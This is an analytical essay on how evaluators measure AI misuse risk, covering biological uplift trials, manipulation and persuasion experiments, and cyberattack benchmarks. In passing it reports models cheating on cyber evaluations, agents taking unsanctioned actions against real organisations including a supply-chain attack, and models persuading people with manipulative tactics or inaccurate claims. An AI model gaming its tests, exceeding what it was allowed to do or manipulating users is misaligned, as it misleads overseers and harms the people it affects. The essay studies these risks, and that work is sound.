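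Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Failure to find the capability in a new model is informative if the procedure reveals it in 90% of attempts on the known model, but means very little if it does so in only 20%. Evaluators also need to know how often the procedure gives a positive result for models that lack the capability, since a test that flags every model equally often can't distinguish between them. A positive control would catch poor technique, but it can't rule out that a new model is hiding a capability that the control model showed openly.

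### Benchmarks or human trials as the standard

SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, benchmarks and other computer-based tests, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. It defends benchmarks while agreeing that uplift studies are more convincing. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop (METR's estimate for LAB-Bench was far higher) and much less to run again, so evaluators can compare every new model with the previous ones. SecureBio thinks critics who dismiss benchmarks are demanding a quality of evidence that the field can't afford at the current pace of releases.

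Vaccaro and colleagues propose making human uplift a core measure of safety and having developers publish results from human trials alongside each model. On this view, a test's low cost and repeatability are little help if its score doesn't reflect what people can do. Scores on safety benchmarks also tend to rise with general ability, so a company can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

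SecureBio's best answer is that trials can mislead too. If the task is too hard or the participants are too inexperienced, a trial may be unable to detect a risk, and readers may take its null result as evidence of safety. The existing trials support this point. Of the nine uplift evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four don't report how many people took part, one had eight people per condition, and only one has public data.

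Vaccaro and colleagues propose stricter standards to prevent this. A trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If it finds no significant effect, researchers should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a limit chosen in advance. Researchers should also avoid harsh corrections for multiple comparisons, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

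The number of people such a trial needs depends mainly on how much uplift counts as a concern. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example. If 6.6% of the control group succeeds, as in the internet group of the Active Site trial, a standard calculation shows that the trial needs about 55 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 530 per group to detect a doubling.

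Anthropic was right to call the Active Site result ambiguous, even for the models in the trial, because the trial could not rule out a twofold increase. The result was unambiguous by the fivefold standard, since the trial had enough people and the upper limit of its estimate was a 2.6-fold increase. But five seems too high a limit, because even a doubling would be serious.

A trial that finds no uplift goes out of date faster than one that finds substantial uplift. As a reader of SecureBio's article pointed out, if one model gives substantial uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too. Finding no uplift from one model doesn't imply that the next will also give none.

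For the releases between trials, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression:

predicted uplift = β₀ + β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the coefficients from past trials, then reserve new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. This is close to SecureBio's proposal to look for correlates of uplift, so the two sides largely agree about the system they want, but they lack the data to build it. Even with two benchmarks, the equation has three unknown coefficients, so researchers would need comparable trials of at least four models to check how well it fits. But the trials so far have used different tasks and different kinds of participants.

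### When safeguards are worth their cost

Until that system exists, companies have to act on a probability. Suppose that, if a model gives novices severe uplift, releasing it without safeguards adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year. Suppose also that safeguards would prevent 60% of that loss and cost $30 million a year, including the value of legitimate research that they block. These figures are invented, but they show how the decision works. If p is the probability that the model gives severe uplift, the safeguards are worth having when

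p × 0.6 × $1,000 million > $30 million, or p > 5%

In the earlier example, a model that passed the quick test had a 15% chance of being dangerous. Safeguards costing $30 million would prevent an expected loss of about $92 million a year, so they are worth adding even though the model is probably harmless. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's decision in May 2025.

The company could then run a human trial. Assume that the trial has a 5% chance of wrongly finding severe uplift in a harmless model. Whether a negative result should change the decision depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting severe uplift that is really there:

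| Evidence about the model | Probability of severe uplift | Are safeguards worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a well-run quick test | 0.6% | No |
| Fails a badly run quick test | 5.3% | Yes, barely |
| Passes the quick test | 15% | Yes |
| Passes, then a trial with 36% power finds nothing | 11% | Yes |
| Passes, then a trial with 80% power finds nothing | 3.7% | No |

The Active Site trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. If a doubling counts as severe, the company should not remove its safeguards on the basis of a negative result from a trial like that.

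The trial with 80% power could change the decision. It has about an 83% chance of finding nothing, in which case the company would save $30 million a year on safeguards and accept an extra expected loss of $22 million, a net gain of about $8 million. Averaged over both possible results, the trial is worth about $6.6 million a year, more than the $1.9 million that the Active Site trial cost. But the company gets this benefit only if the results arrive while people are still using the model.

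A positive result could change whether the company releases the model, but not whether it uses safeguards, which it would already have in place. The result would raise the probability of severe uplift to about 74%. Since the safeguards leave 40% of the loss, the remaining expected loss would rise from about $61 million to $300 million a year. If the benefits of releasing the model were worth $200 million a year, the company should release it before the trial and withdraw it if the result is positive.

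The size of the potential harm can matter more than any of this evidence. If the expected loss from a dangerous model were ten times as large, safeguards would be worth having above a probability of 0.5%, and the probability in every row of the table would justify them. If the loss were a tenth as large, the break-even probability would be 50%, and the probability after a model passed a quick test would be far below that. Two people who agree about the test results can therefore disagree about the decision, which may be one reason Anthropic's evidence did not persuade others to act.

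The calculation also assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevented 20% of the loss instead of 60%, the break-even probability would rise to 15%, and the safeguards would barely be worth their cost for a model that had passed the quick test. They also prevent no loss from conversations on which they don't run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

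## Persuasion and manipulation: counting tactics and measuring changed behaviour

A chatbot can also harm its own user by talking them into a bad decision. Developers can look for this by counting how often a model uses manipulative tactics, or by testing whether people change their minds and act differently after talking to it. Counting takes fewer resources, and it would be a useful proxy if models that used these tactics more often also had more influence over people.

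*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counted the manipulative tactics Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro used and measured changes in people's behaviour. The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and covered public policy, finance and health. The paper defines manipulation as influencing people by getting around or weakening their ability to reason, unlike persuasion with evidence and sound arguments.

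They measure propensity by the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They measure efficacy by how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group.

### How the experiments worked

Participants began by rating their position on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, they said how far they supported a policy, how they would split $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

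- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information.
- Control: participants read a set of cards that favoured one side, without any AI.

Participants then rated their position again. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if the participant crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards had favoured. If participants started neutral or on that side, their belief counted as strengthened when they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

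Finally, participants could act by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and by giving up part of a cash bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. They learned only afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist.

### Effects by subject and country

The counts in the paper give these rates:

| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
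|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
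| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

AI had its largest effects in finance. With explicit steering, the odds of a flipped belief were 3.4 times as high as with cards, compared with 2.1 times in policy and 1.4 times in health. Effects on behaviour were much smaller. AI increased petition signing by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the increase in donations was not statistically significant. In the health experiments, AI had no detectable effect on either action.

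Finance was the only subject in which AI clearly affected what people did with their money. But participants invested the bonus in whatever strategy they had settled on, so the measure also seems to count people who rejected the model's advice and backed their own plan. The increase in investment may therefore partly reflect greater confidence after a long conversation.

The ranking of subjects also depends on the cards. Explicit steering flipped more beliefs in health (55%) than in policy (49%), but its odds ratio was lower because the health cards were so persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which were written as reviews from a focus group, may have appealed to people more than the other cards did. Participants also found the model less engaging, more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in the other experiments. The lower odds ratio therefore doesn't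 show that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

The evidence on differences between countries is weaker than it looks. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to take both kinds of action in the policy and health experiments, although fewer strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not generalise to another.

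However, these tests combine all three conditions, including the people who only read cards. Suppose 30% of card readers and 40% of AI users sign a petition in the UK, compared with 50% and 60% in India. The countries' overall rates differ by 20 points, but AI adds 10 points in both. To find out whether AI's effect varies by country, researchers would need to compare the gap between AI users and card readers in each country.

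### Whether more tactics change more minds

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count manipulative tactics, but only in the policy experiments. Explicit steering raised the share of replies with a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but had no significant effect on any of the four policy outcomes. This is their main evidence that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy.

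Instructions were assigned at random, so differences between the participants can't explain the result. But the estimate is imprecise. A standard calculation puts the effect of explicit steering on the rate of flipped policy beliefs between about −3 and +10 percentage points. If the true effect were +5 points, an experiment of this size would have had little more than a one in three chance of detecting it.

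The other experiments also give some reason to think steering matters. Before rounding, explicit steering had the higher rate in all 12 rows of the table, and the difference was significant in three (one in finance and two in health). The rows are not independent, because the same people appear in several. We also do not know how many tactics the model used outside policy. In health, participants rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable and helpful, so its instructions may have made it better at conversation as well as more manipulative. Still, the results are at least as consistent with a small benefit from manipulation as with no benefit.

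Akbulut and colleagues also looked at which tactics appeared in each conversation. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or act in the way the model encouraged. Belief change was more likely when the model maligned an outside group or cast doubt on sources of information around the person.

These correlations could be badly misleading, because nobody assigned the tactics at random. A model may try frightening people only after milder arguments have failed. Imagine 1,000 conversations in which an appeal to fear always raises the chance of changing someone's mind by 10 percentage points, but the model mostly uses it on resistant people:

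| | People who got a fear appeal | Changed their mind | People who did not | Changed their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 100 | 70 (70%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Resistant | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 190 (38%) | 500 | 260 (52%) |

In the bottom row, the appeal to fear appears to backfire by 14 points. Resistance is a confounder here and could hide a real effect or reverse its apparent direction.

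Akbulut and colleagues presented this analysis as exploratory. They left out rare tactics but reported simple correlations, without adjusting for how resistant people were or correcting for the number of tests. Their simulations suggest that the missing adjustment for resistance is a real problem. When a language model played the participant, 64.5% of the explicitly steered replies contained a tactic, about twice the rate with humans. The researchers think the simulated participants' behaviour probably explains the difference, which would mean that a model's use of tactics depends on how its conversation partner responds.

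Adjusting for people's initial beliefs would help, but some resistance appears only during the conversation. That resistance may be a reaction to an earlier tactic, in which case adjusting for it would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

The judge's errors make the correlations even harder to interpret, because random errors like these tend to make a real relationship look weaker. The judge was right about 95% of clear examples, but only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. On a small sample of that set, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

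Randomising the tactic would show whether it works. At each turn, the model could draft two replies that make the same factual points, only one of which appeals to fear. A coin flip could decide which reply the participant sees, so resistant and receptive people would be equally likely to see the appeal. To measure the effect over a whole conversation, researchers could allow the tactic in a random half of conversations and ban it in the rest. They would need roughly 1,560 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in flipped beliefs.

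Testing whether propensity predicts efficacy across models would require many models or sets of instructions, each with a count of tactics and a measured effect on people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design because it randomly assigns people to one of four models and to either a generic or an information-based prompt. Counting tactics in those conversations would be a start, but eight combinations of model and prompt are too few for a precise answer.

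### What persuades people about politics

Much larger experiments on political persuasion suggest that the eight tactics may not be the most important thing to count. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments randomly varied the model, its persuasion strategy and whether it had information about the user. In the average condition, people who talked with a model ended up 9.4 points closer to its side on a 100-point scale than people who had no such conversation.

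Some changes to the model or its instructions mattered much more than others:

| Change | Additional persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the replies that another model predicts will persuade best (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
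| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than telling it to reframe the issue in moral terms or to use "deep canvassing" (a technique built on listening and personal stories).

The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, though the claims did not have to be true. When told to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o persuaded more people, but the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

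The eight tactics in the DeepMind study don't include simply stating something false, so a model that persuades people with dozens of claims, a third of them wrong, could have a propensity of zero.

Deliberate lying may not make a model more persuasive, though. In one comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, and its persuasiveness fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test.

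*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether the amount of information causes the persuasion. It compared AI with elite debaters, who could prepare in advance and earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI was 4.6 points more persuasive. The researchers then made the AI match the debaters' message length and writing speed. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, became 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Because its messages were also shorter and slower, the drop in claims may not explain the whole difference.

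Effects on support for candidates are smaller. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. In a related experiment on whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points, perhaps because people's initial opinions were weaker. Scientific American reports that Lin's team also studied about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland and found larger effects there than in the American election.

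Lin and colleagues analysed 27 strategies that the models used and found that factual information was among the best predictors of success. If the models chose these strategies during the conversation, this analysis has the same weakness as DeepMind's correlations. But its result is more believable because the experiments that randomly assigned models to use facts found the same thing.

### From opinions to actions

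A change of opinion is itself a proxy if the concern is what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions, which required entering their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. These effects are larger than the 5 to 7 points in the DeepMind study, but the control groups differed. DeepMind's read one-sided arguments, while the control group in the petition experiments chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

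The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Opinion change therefore failed as what drug researchers call a trial-level surrogate for action, since a condition's effect on opinions barely predicted its effect on signatures.

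With so few conditions, failing to find a correlation is not strong evidence that there is none. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence intervals are about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second.

The results for individual strategies are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition compared with other instructions, but the effect on signing was about the same (12 points against 13). In the second, this strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points. A developer who used opinion surveys to find the most dangerous instructions could therefore pick the ones least effective at getting people to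 act.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising people are different processes. The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on signing among those who did. An opinion survey would largely miss the effect on people who already agreed but acted only after talking to a chatbot.

AI can also persuade people to donate real money. In the last of the experiments on expert persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. People may be much harder to persuade when they have more than £1 to lose.

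### How long the effects last

Surveys taken right after a conversation overstate its lasting effect. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on support for candidates lasted that long.

The experiments on expert persuaders had the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people in the fundraising experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

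An effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is notable for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. It also suggests that people had not merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But anyone trying to influence an election would have to reach voters repeatedly or shortly before they vote. Researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

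### From a paid conversation to an election

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part and had to talk to the model for at least a turn or two. In an election, most voters will never start the conversation. A rough formula for one side's gain is

change in vote share = share of voters reached × share of those who converse × change in votes among those who converse × fraction that lasts until election day

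In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated how many people would talk to a chatbot about politics. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

Chen and colleagues also found that a chatbot's effect on support for an immigration policy was about 5 percentage points after five weeks. If that entire change in opinion became a change in votes, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people who saw it. Even this estimate assumes that people who respond to an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid participants, and that a new opinion about college tuition changes how people vote.

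In the same experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as human campaign videos. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. These estimates don't establish that chatbots are cheaper, because they assume that chatbots would keep their full effect in the real world while videos would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. That 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts Chen and colleagues had asked about videos. The highest was 60% and the median was 14%. With the median answer, the videos would cost only about $7 per voter. Some difference in treatment is fair, since people can ignore a video but have to take part in a conversation.

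The chatbots also ran on models from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may persuade better. A change in reach would matter more. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to buy advertisements to reach them. In a hypothetical case, if 20% of voters discussed an election with an assistant that favoured one candidate, and this changed the votes of 5% of them, the candidate would gain one percentage point. A biased assistant with a large audience could therefore matter more than a highly persuasive campaign bot that few people use.

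Opposing messages reduce the effect further. An experiment usually gives people one side of an argument and compares them with people who heard neither side. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots on the same voters, two experiments could each find a large effect while the election result stays the same. A chatbot may also replace a leaflet or a canvasser that would have persuaded the same voter. Its causal effect is then only the difference between the two effects.

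Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so its effect on unsuspecting voters could differ. Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between a chatbot that presented itself as a human and one that said it was an AI, but both argued openly for their side, and people might react differently to an assistant that seemed neutral.

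### Tactics that fail

Manipulation may be wrong even when it doesn't work, so manipulative tactics may matter as more than a sign that a model might influence people. If a chatbot invents a deadline to frighten a user into a bad investment, it has bypassed the user's judgement or tried to, and many people would object even if the user saw through it. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm. They distinguish it from outcome harm, which depends on whether people change their beliefs or behaviour to their own detriment.

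On this view, propensity is almost the outcome itself, so a weak correlation with belief change is no reason to stop measuring it. Its construct validity matters much more. The judge's poor performance on difficult cases and the equal counting of mild social pressure and making people doubt their own memory both become serious weaknesses.

The argument is strongest for explicit steering, where somebody has told the model to manipulate. Without that instruction, it is less clear who has wronged the user. But a developer who releases a model knowing that nearly 9% of its replies contain a manipulative tactic bears some responsibility.

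Measuring only efficacy would create a different problem, because it counts everyone who moves towards the model's position, including people who heard a good argument and people who are better off for having changed their minds. Someone whom a model persuades to move their savings from a risky fund to a safe one may have no complaint about the result, even if they would object to the model's methods.

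As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". A high rate of manipulative replies would not be enough to break this rule. A regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely, which is a causal claim, and there would again be little evidence for using propensity as a proxy.

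Experiments can provide only part of that evidence. Researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm, so they have to infer it from small donations and investments. Small losses can also add up. If a chatbot manipulated a million people into wasting $10 each, they would lose $10 million in total, but a regulator who assessed the harm person by person might not consider any of it significant.

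## Cyberattacks: challenge scores, observed attacks and causal risk models

Evaluators can test hacking more directly than most other kinds of misuse. They can build a vulnerable computer system, let an AI model attack it and see whether the model gets in. A break-in on a test system is still a proxy for harm, because the harm from a real attack also depends on who launches it, how well the victim is defended and what the attacker could have done without AI.

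### What security challenges measure

Many cyber benchmarks borrow from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) considered 24 benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or a language model as the judge. They kept Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

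Checking for a flag needs no judge, so these scores avoid one problem with tests of chatbot answers. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. Scores can also be too low if testers limit computing power. AISI found that models solve harder tasks when they can use more of it.

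Scores have risen quickly. *CyberGym* (2025) introduced a benchmark based on flaws in open-source software. The models it tested solved 27.2% of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) lists developer-reported scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the increase may come from more generous test conditions, since some of the 2025 tests were run without the models' extended reasoning to save money.

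AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time human experts take to do the task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the trend predicted.

Longer simulations test whether a model can combine these skills. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

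### Why a high score may not mean more attacks

In February 2025, Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that such scores provide little evidence about risk. They point out that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard but provides only part of the evidence needed to estimate its frequency. Attackers will adopt an AI tool only if it has some advantage over their existing methods, such as lower costs, more victims, less need for expertise or a better chance of evading defences. The damage depends on who adopts the tool and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

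Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write fluent phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering website names.

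If losing free website names cut phishing that sharply, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not limiting it. How fluent the emails are may even be the wrong thing to measure. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply.

The phishing figures don't show that AI had no effect. If AI had increased phishing by 10% while the closure cut it by 30%, the total would still have fallen by 23%. AI could also have made attacks more successful without changing their number. Or criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

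Lukošiūtė and Swanda also compare cyber evaluations with research on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a computer vision system. Although one paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, they found no documented case of criminals using the sophisticated versions of this attack to do harm. People who want to fool a camera can wear a mask instead. The comparison is a good reason to ask what alternatives attackers have, but it is only one precedent, and hacking tools have a much longer record of criminal use.

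### Experiments with human attackers

The best available evidence on whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of their 157 participants access to leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026.

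AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed an attack. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

An effect of 18 points would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. If each arm had 39 novices and AI raised their completion rate from 30% to 48%, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about −3 to +39 points. The difference in effect between novices and technical participants is even less certain, so the trial provides only weak evidence that novices benefit more.

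AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seems to have given people basic skills or the motivation to continue. If so, AI might increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it increases each attacker's chance of success.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, although this difference was not significant either. The comparison excludes everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, their times would raise the AI group's average, and the comparison would understate how much AI speeds up people who would have finished anyway.

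Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed at least three further attempts to get an answer. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards in place. A criminal using a model without safeguards might get more help.

Other studies have weaker designs. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta had 62 employees, half of them security experts, spend an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both the search engine and its Llama 3 model. Everyone did the stages in this order, so practice could have made the model look more useful than it was, and tiredness could have made it look less so.

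*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live 24-hour competition in which every participant in the study had access to an AI assistant. The logs record how people worked with the assistant but can't show how they would have done without it. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single beginner, who was one of the researchers. They compared her results with a survey of 29 people who had tried the same challenges, and sensibly did not run a significance test.

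Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, reports that in a larger competition, 73.3% of teams with AI agents completed challenges, compared with 46% of human-only teams. The data covers 120 teams with AI and 958 without (Mitchell, 2026, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*).

Neither account describes random assignment, so the teams with AI may already have been better. Suppose that AI has no effect, and that skilled teams succeed 85% of the time and other teams 27% of the time. If 80% of the AI teams but only 33% of the human-only teams are skilled, the AI teams will succeed 73% of the time and the human-only teams 46%. Mitchell also reports that AI helped experienced teams most and that less-skilled teams had weaker results, the reverse of the pattern in the RAND trial. Selection could explain this too, since novices who choose to compete with AI agents may differ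 from novices who don't.

### When the model does most of the work

RAND's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models carry out tasks on a computer. By April 2026, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 could solve every challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no one in the trial had solved. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

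The researchers ran the agents themselves instead of holding a second trial with novices, and some beginners would struggle to install the software. One model also used progress that another had already made on the same system, so not every attempt started from scratch. But if an agent can complete a challenge alone, a novice no longer has to understand and apply each answer. Having to do so probably held back many of the participants in 2025.

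Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument is therefore weaker than it was in early 2025. They listed low cost and little need for expertise among the reasons attackers might adopt AI, and agents now offer both, at least against systems like those in the challenges. Restricting access to the best models would delay attackers only briefly. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same lag, open-weight models would match the ones in RAND's re-test by about November 2026.

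Other parts of their argument still hold. Attackers still need a reason to attack and a way to collect the money without being caught. Criminals who could already break into such systems may save time but gain no new ability. Defenders can use the same agents to find and fix flaws first. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. These tests would be more realistic but more expensive, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

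### What an observed attack proves

AI misuse has already occurred in real attacks. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites a 2024 account by Microsoft of hackers, including the Russian state group Forest Blizzard, using commercial language models to prepare cyber operations.

One such case is enough to prove that a capable attacker can get a model's help and finds it worth using. It doesn't show that the model made any attack possible, because a state group has skilled staff and other tools. To say how likely it is that an attack would have failed without AI, one needs to know the attacker's chance of success with AI (p₁) and without it (p₀). If AI never turns a success into a failure, the probability that a successful attack depended on AI is

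(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose AI raises a state group's chance of success from 30% to 33%. Only about 9% of its successful attacks would then depend on AI. If AI raises a novice's chance from 1% to 20%, 95% of the novice's successful attacks would depend on it. Incident reports could say that both attackers used a language model, but they would usually contain no evidence about p₀, the chance of success without AI.

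Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious activity. The database could show which groups use AI and for what, but the most active groups may also be the most likely to try new tools, so a correlation might not mean that AI increased their activity. The database would be more useful if it recorded when companies closed attackers' accounts. Researchers could then check whether a group's attacks declined relative to those of similar groups after its accounts were closed, although a group that switched to another model might show no decline.

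Researchers can more easily work out what would have happened without AI when no human intended the attack. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. Since nobody had sanctioned these actions, they presumably would not have happened without the agents. But the incident is poor evidence about criminals, and it can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This finding is a useful warning, but the rate in simulations is a proxy for the rate in ordinary use.

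### A causal model of ransomware

Murray and colleagues built nine causal risk models for cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the four factors in their general methodology: attackers, attempts, probability of success and damage.

They first chose **scenarios** by combining types of attacker, target and attack. They favoured combinations that had been common and in which they expected AI to make a difference. In one of the nine scenarios, criminal groups of about ten people steal data from companies with 75 to 250 employees, encrypt the companies' files and demand a ransom.

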